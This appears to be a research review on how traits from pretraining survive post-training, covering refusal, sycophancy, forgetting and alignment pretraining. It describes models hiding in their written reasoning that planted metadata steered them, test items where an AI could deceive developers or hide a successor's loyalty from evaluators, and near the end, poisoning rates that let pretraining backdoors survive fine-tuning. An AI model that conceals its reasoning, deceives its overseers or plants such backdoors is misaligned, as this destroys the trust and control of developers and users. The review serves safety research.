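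To find the training examples responsible, the researchers took 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied, and averaged the difference in activations between the two models' answers. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses matched this average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with edited data and tested the results on 120 prompts from real chat logs.

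| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove pairs with responses from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Every run forked from the same SFT checkpoint, so comparing them shows that about 8% of the preference pairs caused most of the harmful behaviour. Filtering and swapping both made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered its score on school maths. Because the experiment varied only the preference data, it shows how easily DPO can undo part of what SFT taught, but not whether DPO would have undone less with a different base model.

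### Hint-following across four checkpoints

A smaller case study suggests that a model's honesty about the reasons for its answers can also rise in SFT and fall in DPO. Dhoot, working in the Second Look Fellowship, tested OLMo 3 after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. He selected 100 exam questions that the base model could answer correctly at least half the time, and put a wrong answer in metadata attached to each one. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times. A judge model recorded whether the checkpoint gave the planted answer and, if so, whether its written reasoning concealed that the metadata had influenced it.

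The base model followed the hint in about 10% of attempts. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, fell slightly after DPO and was lowest after RLVR. Concealment was highest in the base model, fell to 43% of hint-following answers after SFT, rose above 50% after DPO and changed little during RLVR.

The base model's high concealment rate is mostly an artefact. In about 85% of the answers that counted as concealing, it wrote very long text that often repeated the question and never discussed the metadata. In others, it answered before reasoning or without reasoning. It also needed a different prompt with worked examples because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

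The comparison between SFT and DPO is more informative. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the answer planted in the metadata was different, and gave the planted answer anyway. After DPO, it more often changed a constant or reinterpreted the question so that its working seemed to lead to the planted answer. Results on a second set of 60 questions were similar but noisier. If the result holds, SFT brought out an openness about the conflict that was partly lost by the end of the DPO stage. The study covers only one model lineage and cannot show which part of the DPO stage was responsible.

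Other behaviours change at different stages of training. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of conflicts between social roles, OLMo 2 favoured benevolence in 37% of family dilemmas as a base model, 64% after SFT and 83% in the final version. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR on how OLMo 3 chooses between risky options.

### Behaviours that start before SFT

Although 30,000 preference pairs may account for most of one bad habit, an attempt to remove other habits by finding the responsible examples in OLMo 3's SFT data mostly failed, apparently because the model had acquired many of those habits during midtraining.

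To save compute, the researchers approximated SFT by training a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full dataset. They chose behaviours that were more common after this training, such as refusing requests, telling users that their feelings are valid, and presenting both sides of a dispute. For each behaviour, they used several methods to rank the examples by likely influence, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. Removing these examples generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random, with refusal the main exception.

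The ranking methods were of some use in a test with a known cause. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing half the data at random lowered this to 13.9%, while removing the half that a language-model judge ranked highest lowered it to zero.

Two further results suggested that the behaviours came from midtraining. SFT on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone, brought out many of the same behaviours. The researchers also took answers from the finished SFT model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. It produced most of the behaviours. The exceptions were refusal and the validation of feelings, which suggests that the model learned those two during SFT.

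Removing every bold marker from the SFT data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. This finding is less certain than the others because a quick outside replication found much more bold text in the midtrained model, and reported that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it in the answers.

The researchers then repeated part of the work from a checkpoint without midtraining. This model needed four times as much SFT before it acted like an assistant, but then showed mostly the same behaviours. Midtraining therefore isn't necessary for these behaviours if the SFT data are broad. It seems to matter more when the data are narrow, because the gap between narrow and full SFT was larger in the model without midtraining. This is closer to a controlled comparison than most work on released checkpoints, but the difference in training length makes it hard to say how much midtraining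 contributed.

Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user without good reason, shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They presented a short moral account, inserted a verdict as though the model had given it, and had the user state the opposite opinion. They then measured how much more often the model abandoned its verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark.

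In most lineages, this behaviour was present before post-training. In OLMo 3, with 7 billion weights, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the data began to include instructions. In Apertus, an open Swiss model with 8 billion weights, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, the median difference between the base and final models was 0.11, and the behaviour increased in some lineages and decreased in others.

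These averages hide large changes in which questions lead a model to yield to the user's opinion. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user's opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant. Both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

Huang and Cai measured how well earlier checkpoints predict this question-by-question pattern of sycophancy in the finished model, beyond what their answers without pressure already predict. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the base model scored at most 0.15 for the six assistants they compared most closely. The best related model from the same base scored at most 0.44, and the assistant's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98. A base model and its finished assistant can therefore have similar average levels of sycophancy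 even when almost none of the base model's pattern survives post-training.

The OLMo 3 RL-Zero models, which had no SFT or DPO, kept much more. With all forms of pressure combined, the base model scored 0.33 to 0.94 as a predictor of the five RL-Zero models, against 0.09 for Instruct and 0.04 for Think. This fits the theoretical expectation that SFT overwrites more than reinforcement learning does, but the RL-Zero models also had far less training overall. The result also depends on the prompt format. When Huang and Cai used the chat template instead of plain speaker labels, the score for one RL-Zero model fell from 0.81 to 0.20.

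### How much knowledge ordinary post-training loses

The missing control matters less for facts. Post-training data contain relatively few obscure facts, so a model that had not learned one in pretraining would probably not learn it later. If a model can recall such a fact after post-training, it most plausibly learned it in pretraining.

Average scores are still a poor measure of what a model has kept, because new right answers can offset lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers question by question. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, and backward transfer as the share answered incorrectly before and correctly after.

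Guessing inflates both numbers on multiple-choice tests. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, the expected forgetting from guesswork alone is

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after. The fraction estimates how many questions the model first got right by luck, and the second factor is the chance of getting them wrong later. Suppose a model scores 40% both before and after training on questions with four options. Then F_chance is (0.6/3) × 0.6, or 12%, so an observed forgetting rate of 12% would be no evidence of lost knowledge. At accuracies of 80% and 70%, guesswork accounts for only 2%. Harmon and colleagues subtract this figure from the observed rate.

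The study applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 groups of questions. It classed forgetting of less than 10% as low and 10–20% as moderate.

| Type of training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate | Limited |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
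| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Large in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training of an assistant on little data | Low | Low, except in maths |
| Reasoning training of an assistant on much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. These losses are far smaller than the "catastrophic" forgetting often described in research on sequential training. But a developer who adds cultural or factual material to pretraining should expect to lose more of it than the average score implies.

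Some of the apparent forgetting comes from changes in how models answer. Code-trained models sometimes put the answer inside a program, and some reasoning models gave a number where the test expected a letter. The base models also received worked examples in the prompt, while the assistants did not. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

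They group SFT and reinforcement learning together because forgetting looked similar under both. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but that advantage is not obvious among released models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the similarity is weak evidence against the advantage.

### Which internal structures carry over

Comparing the models' internals can help distinguish lost knowledge from a change in behaviour. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used pairs of false and true statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced its activations at one position and layer with those from the true statement, and measured how far its answer moved towards "true". Repeating this at every position and layer shows where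 the information that determines the answer is located.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base model and Meta's assistant had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. This alone doesn't prove that the assistant inherited its map from the base model, since unrelated models might also concentrate such information at the city, the country and the end of the prompt. Transplanting activations between the two models gives stronger evidence, because activations from the base model nearly always worked in the assistant, while those from the assistant often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

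The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements also carried over. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the base model's activations and applied it to the assistant's. Across six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of a classifier trained on the assistant's activations.

The refusal direction found in the base model, by contrast, had little effect in the assistant. The assistant refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made the assistant refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

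These figures suggest that post-training builds a new refusal mechanism, but the base model's direction already worked poorly in the base model. That model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction lowered this only to 17%. The direction did transfer to another model trained from the same base with SFT alone, where adding it caused refusals of 85% of harmless requests.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for personality traits such as malice and sycophancy from successive OLMo 3 checkpoints. Directions from the first 0.22% of pretraining could still push the finished assistant towards the corresponding trait. The representation did change a good deal during pretraining, as the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end.

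DPO made the assistant harder to push towards malice and sycophancy. This is consistent with the finding that DPO reduced refusals, because a model can comply with a harmful request without taking on a malicious personality. The increased resistance suggests that DPO left the underlying directions in place and mainly changed how readily they affect behaviour, so a trait that has become rare in the assistant's answers may still be present in its weights.

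### Traces of the pretraining order

The order of the pretraining data provides a built-in control, which is rare for released models. Developers usually shuffle the data, so a text's position is unrelated to its content. A model from an unrelated training run should therefore show no correlation between the probability it gives each text and the text's position in the original run. If a fine-tuned model does show this correlation, it must have inherited a trace of the original order.

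*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that relies on language models' tendency to give slightly higher probability to texts they saw later in training. The test checks whether probability rises with the order in which the model saw the texts. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the test also subtracts the log-probability that an independent model gives to each text, which reduces noise.

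Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo through SFT, preference optimisation or the averaging of several fine-tuned models. For 35 of them, a trend as strong as the observed one would arise by chance less than once in 100 million trials. The trace can also survive further pretraining. The order of the first pass through the data was still detectable in one 7-billion-weight OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens, and in a later version after another 2.3 trillion.

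The test also revealed a likely error in Pythia's documentation. One 2.8-billion-weight model is labelled as trained on deduplicated data, but the test detected the order of the original dataset instead. The probability of a trend at least that strong arising by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers who match that model's checkpoints with its documented training text may have been using the wrong text.

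These traces are very weak. Even in the original models, the correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At 0.01, order accounts for a hundredth of one percent of the variation in the ranks. The p-values are tiny because the tests used very large numbers of texts. They indicate how strong the evidence for a trace is, not how large the trace is or how much it affects the model's answers. Fine-tuning can also obscure the trace, but the three Pythia derivatives with the weakest evidence had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with their loss on pretraining text rising from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

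## Models pretrained from scratch on altered data

Researchers can pretrain the same model twice, once on ordinary data and once on altered data, and then give both versions identical post-training. This provides the control that a published checkpoint series lacks and all four scores needed to calculate retention. Pretraining twice is expensive, so the models have at most about 7 billion weights, and researchers often train each version only once.

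Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, training models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. In their best method, a classifier scored every sentence in the corpus, and a marker before each sentence labelled it good or bad. The model learned from both kinds of text, and at test time the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker. This lowered the average toxicity score of its output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Adding the markers only late in training worked less well. The score for leaked personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. The researchers did not check whether the effect would outlast assistant training.

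### Documents about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse because so much of their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion.

The control model used unfiltered text, and its pretraining checkpoint came from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtered biology data. For another model, a keyword filter removed 8–9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI. The remaining two models used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers,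 while the other's showed them choosing the aligned action in similar situations. These documents imitated forms such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, closely modelled on OLMo 3's. SFT used 2.15 million conversations, and DPO used about 260,000 pairs. The models did not go through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has since tested reinforcement learning with the same documents.

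The main test has 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers also generated the synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, which test whether the effect extends to situations outside the documents.

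The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For models after post-training, it gives separate scores with no system prompt, with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", and with one that calls the assistant helpful, honest and harmless (HHH).

| Questions | Model | Base model | After: no prompt | After: AI prompt | After: HHH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Control | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
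| | Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| | Misalignment documents | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| | Alignment documents | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Textbooks | Control | 39.6 | 29.2 | 38.8 | 31.3 |
| | Filtered | 21.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| | Misalignment documents | 40.1 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| | Alignment documents | 5.9 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 7.1 |

### How much of the difference survived

The base-model prompts all began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence, so retention should be calculated from the AI prompt column, the closest match after post-training. On the article questions, the model trained on the alignment documents scored 35.5 percentage points below the control before post-training and 28.6 points below it afterwards, a retention of 0.81. On the textbook questions, retention was 0.87. Filtering had a smaller effect, with a retention of 0.70 on the article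 questions and 0.73 on the textbook questions. Using the column for no system prompt instead would lower the alignment documents' retention on the article questions from 0.81 to 0.61, mainly because the control did better without the prompt.

These scores also provide a rough test of the prediction that preference training preserves ratios of odds. Before post-training, the control's odds of a misaligned choice on the article questions were 8.0 times those of the model with alignment documents. Afterwards, they were 4.9 times as high. On a log scale, 77% of the difference survived, compared with 76% on the textbook questions. The loss may come from SFT, which preceded DPO and should overwrite more according to the theory, but these scores measure only the combined effect of the two stages.

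Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions. The misalignment rates stayed close to their levels at the end of post-training, whereas the elasticity theory predicts a return towards each base model. This is evidence against a strong pull back towards the base models, at least over that amount of training.

The effects persisted less on other measures. On a test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, post-training removed most of the differences between the models. The alignment documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers, and none was consistently better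 than the others.

The choice of test also limits what can be concluded from a retention of 0.81. A two-option question measures which action a model picks when both are given, and a model might pick well there but act differently during a long task. The models had also practised the format. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which the researchers reused in SFT so that the models could answer the test. This practice may have helped preserve the models' answers in that format, and an open-ended test without it could show lower retention.

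The control also had the strongest bias towards one answer position of the models in the comparison. Tice and colleagues rightly asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, but under this method a model that always chose the same position would have a misalignment rate of 50%. Some of the control's 41–45% misalignment rate may therefore reflect position bias instead of a real preference for misaligned actions, which would make the documents look more effective than they were.

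The error bars cover eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, but not repeated training runs. Each version was trained only once because a complete run took about 20,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $35,000. Chance is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap that appears on both question sets and in several related models, but it is a more plausible explanation for gaps of a few points.

The size of the gap may also depend on how weak the control is. OLMo 3's own 7-billion-parameter assistant, which was not trained on the alignment documents, chose the misaligned action on 13.6% of the article questions with the AI prompt, close to the 12.4% for the model that was. It had about ten times as much pretraining as that model and scored much higher on general tests. The same documents might improve a stronger model by much less.

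### Why the best-aligned model got slightly worse

With the AI prompt, the model trained on alignment documents made misaligned choices on 9.2% of the article questions before post-training and 12.4% afterwards. On the textbook questions, the rate rose from 5.9% to 9.6%. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch in the data. The synthetic documents were about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about users who ask for dangerous or toxic content. Few of those examples would have taught the model what to do in situations where it could deceive its developers.

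This fits the coverage argument about SFT, but it explains only why post-training failed to improve the model, not why the model got worse. Comparing all the versions suggests a simpler explanation, that post-training moves every model towards a middling rate. Models that began well above 30% on the article questions came down, and models that began well below 30% went up. The filtered model began at 30.9% and ended at 31.4%. If so, the rise from 9.2% to 12.4% is ordinary dilution, and the safety data had little effect in either direction. The model with misalignment documents throughout pretraining is the one exception to this pattern, since it began at 50.8% and ended at 26.8%.

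### Misaligned and toxic text that later training corrected

The misalignment documents made the base model slightly worse on the article questions and had practically no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model did better than the control on both sets, so the change was reversed in the sense defined earlier. A retention figure would mean little because the initial gap was only 6 points on the article questions and half a point on the textbook questions.

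Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The idea comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who trained models with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a heavily cleaned web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25% of the total, and trained each mix twice with different random seeds. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

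| Pretraining data | Prompts | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | ToxiGen | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% 4chan | ToxiGen | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |

The forum posts made the base model more toxic and the final model much less toxic. Retention on ToxiGen was −0.2 after SFT and −1.4 after DPO. If DPO started from the SFT models, as is usual, this is also a clear example of a latent difference, because the two models were less than 2 points apart on ToxiGen after SFT, but the same preference data then lowered one score by 10 points and the other by less than half a point. More forum text was not always better. With 20% of it, the scores after DPO were 29.3 on ToxiGen and 16.0 on RealToxicityPrompts.

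Li and colleagues explain the effect by how the model stores concepts. A model has to represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, they define the concept's entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A concept's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a shared direction. In a very small model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added examples of it. Similarly, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so that any training against toxicity also affects them.

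The evidence from the larger models is consistent with this but modest. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head, a small component of the network. Adding 25% forum text raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, although more heads became highly accurate. Steering is a stronger test because it pushes the activations directly away from the toxic direction. With weak steering, the model trained on C4 alone scored 36.3 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% forum text scored 16.3. The two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well.

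These results are hard to reconcile with the ideal theory of preference training, in which the same reward shifts both models' log-odds equally. This may be because the theory assumes that the preference pairs cover all the relevant responses. With limited pairs, a model that has a distinct direction for toxicity can generalise from a few examples to other toxic text, while the other model may learn only to avoid the responses it was shown. C4 is unusually clean, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of adding toxic text to an ordinary web corpus, which already contains some.

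The same mechanism probably doesn't explain the result with misalignment documents. Both experiments exposed the model to bad examples throughout pretraining, which supports a shared mechanism, but the control in the AI experiment had also read plenty about misaligned AI because its web text was unfiltered. When Tice and colleagues added misalignment documents only in midtraining or afterwards, the finished models were worse than the control. The rate in the odd model had also dropped sharply within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still reading misalignment documents. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in the set-up that would account for this.

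The data order also differed, because the control reused an existing checkpoint while the models with documents throughout pretraining were trained on the web text in a new order. With only one run of each, the difference in results could come from the order, the control's position bias or chance. A second run of both models would be more informative than further analysis of the existing ones.

### A safety difference that instruction tuning hides

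Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) changed the training text much more extensively. They scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 for harmfulness, then used language models to rewrite the harmful ones. The models turned pages scoring 1 to 3 into explanations that put the subject in context, and pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker refuses a harmful request. The researchers also made short moral lessons from these. In the full version, they scattered a special warning token through harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two.

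The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Before post-training, this was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning that included refusals brought both close to zero, so a test at this point would have suggested that the pretraining data no longer mattered. They then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The rate rose to 38.8% in the ordinary model and 8.4% in the full safety-pretrained version.

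The altered data therefore left a latent difference. Training on harmless maths brought it out, so an ordinary developer could bring it out by accident. The scores before instruction tuning come from completion prompts and those after it come from requests, so comparing them does not properly measure how much of the effect was retained.

The comparison of 38.8% with 8.4% also mixes several changes. The full version's instruction tuning included the warning token in about 10% of the safety examples, so post-training was not quite identical. The token also enables SafeBeam, a way of generating text that considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the token. A set of runs without the token gives a cleaner estimate of the text's own effect.

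| Pretraining text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the finished model slightly worse, which agrees with the finding on toxic text. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The better results with rewritten text fit this argument, but each addition also gave the model more examples of behaviour that scores well on the safety tests. The refusals in particular closely resemble post-training data. They may have lasted because the model saw so many of them across 600 billion tokens of pretraining, rather than because pretraining stores behaviour in a special way.

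After maths fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30% when the warning token had been used only in instruction tuning, compared with about 8% when it had been in the pretraining data.

### Early and late insertion

Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents later. In the table, "Midtraining" means they spread 500 million tokens of documents over the 50 billion tokens of that stage. "End" means they mixed the same 500 million tokens with an equal amount of earlier midtraining data in an extra stage. Each score is the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions with the AI prompt.

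| Documents | Insertion | Base model | After post-training | Retention (points) | Retention (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 41.0 | – | – |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Alignment | Midtraining | 6.0 | 20.2 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Alignment | End | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Misalignment | Midtraining | 67.2 | 46.8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Misalignment | End | 73.5 | 47.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

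Late insertion had the largest effect on the base models but lost more of that effect in post-training. The difference is clearer in log-odds, because a fall from 6.0% to 0.9% hardly changes the gap in percentage points but greatly changes the odds. Even so, late insertion produced almost as good a final model as insertion throughout, with less than a tenth of the documents. It also had no exact control, because the comparison model did not receive the additional billion tokens.

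Developers can insert the documents late using an existing base model, and the process takes little compute to repeat. Late insertion also lowered the average score on seven capability tests slightly less, from 49% to 47%, compared with 45% when the documents were included throughout training. The content of the documents mattered as much as the timing. In midtraining, stories about admirable AI characters helped far less than documents about the kinds of situations in the test, perhaps because long stories contain relatively little about how an AI should behave.

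The higher retention with early insertion could come from the timing or from the amount, since the early-insertion models had seen about eleven times as many synthetic tokens. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They used the rewritten text, refusals and warning tokens from *Safety Pretraining*, and trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Training began with safe pages only, and they added the safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never received it. The table gives the start times with the lowest attack success rates.

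| Stage | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the best start time was earlier after maths fine-tuning than before it. Longer exposure may therefore make the effect more durable, which is consistent with the higher retention from early insertion in the AI experiment. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best at all three stages, probably because the method depends on a reliable link between harmful text and the warning token. Sam and colleagues found that earlier starts separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly in the activations, which supports this explanation. However, SafeBeam worked better against jailbreaks (prompts optimised to overcome refusals) with a start at 20% or 60%.

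The start time also determined the amount of safety material. The four models trained on mixes that contained it for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the amount alone cannot explain the results, because more material did not consistently make a model safer. An intermediate amount could still be best, just as a 10–15% share of forum posts worked best against toxicity. A cleaner design would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear in training.

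The uncertainty bands around the attack success rates come from repeatedly sampling answers from each model, not from repeating pretraining, so the differences between neighbouring start times could be partly chance. All three models given safety material kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore tests how early to begin, but not whether the effect of early material would last if the material stopped. Experiments on the last stretch of pretraining better isolate the separate advantage of recent data.

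### Knowledge that filtering kept out

Removing facts appears to have a more durable effect than changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They listed terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on such subjects, and their strict filter removed every training document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens in total, with and without the filter, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous but not directly dangerous biology.

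The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated tests. The multiple-choice version was less reliable. Directly manipulating the activations raised the filtered models' scores on it, but not on the version without visible alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The two-option questions about AI behaviour may have the same weakness, which is a reason to treat their results with caution.

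Further training on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects, when the researchers applied it to an unfiltered model. When they fine-tuned the filtered models directly on the hazardous subjects, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the post-training safeguards.

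An attacker with the right data could continue training for longer, though obtaining those data may be the main obstacle. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer.

The study did not instruction-tune the models, so it does not measure how much of the change would survive a normal pipeline. But training directly on the missing subject is a much harder test than ordinary SFT, which contains little specialist virology. Preference training should restore even less, since it cannot add new answers. The knowledge would most likely stay absent until someone supplied it again.

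O'Brien and colleagues use the difference between knowledge and behaviour to explain why filtering worked for them but not for harmful requests. When they tested several of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered version was not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that specialist facts come from a few documents, so a model without those documents has no other way to learn them. A tendency to be toxic or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text or from a little fine-tuning.

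This explains most of the results, but filtering can also have a lasting effect on behaviour. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, and about 70% of that reduction survived post-training. Adding good examples, in the form of alignment documents, worked much better. When those documents were included, filtering the rest of the corpus made little further difference to the finished model. Its misalignment rate on the article questions was 10.6% with filtering and 12.4% without it.

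## Poisoned pretraining data after fine-tuning

In most studies of whether pretraining changes survive, post-training changes the control model as well as the altered one. Poisoning experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose a behaviour that ordinary models never show, such as answering in random characters when the request contains a certain phrase. The control therefore scores about zero at every stage. Retention is then the poisoned model's score after a stage divided by its score before it, and even a small remaining effect is easy to detect.

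However, studies often have no score from before supervised fine-tuning, because a backdoor aimed at an assistant may not show up until the model has learned to answer requests, so several measure only what is left at the end of training.

An influential early study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), trained backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, one of which made the model insert vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors outlasted standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, particularly in larger models. But the researchers had added them after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The study left open whether poisoned web text could have the same effect during pretraining.

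### Four planted behaviours

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first test with poison in the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. The documents imitated conversations but didn't use the post-training format, which an outside attacker wouldn't know. All the models then went through SFT and DPO on ordinary helpfulness and safety data.

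| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

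Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor were indistinguishable from clean ones. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate, this backdoor worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens poisoned, and 0.001% was the lowest rate at which it clearly survived.

Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if the finished model measurably differs from a clean one. A backdoor could therefore lose much of its strength during SFT and still count as persistent. They describe the base models only through sample outputs, which aren't enough to measure how much of the original effect survived.

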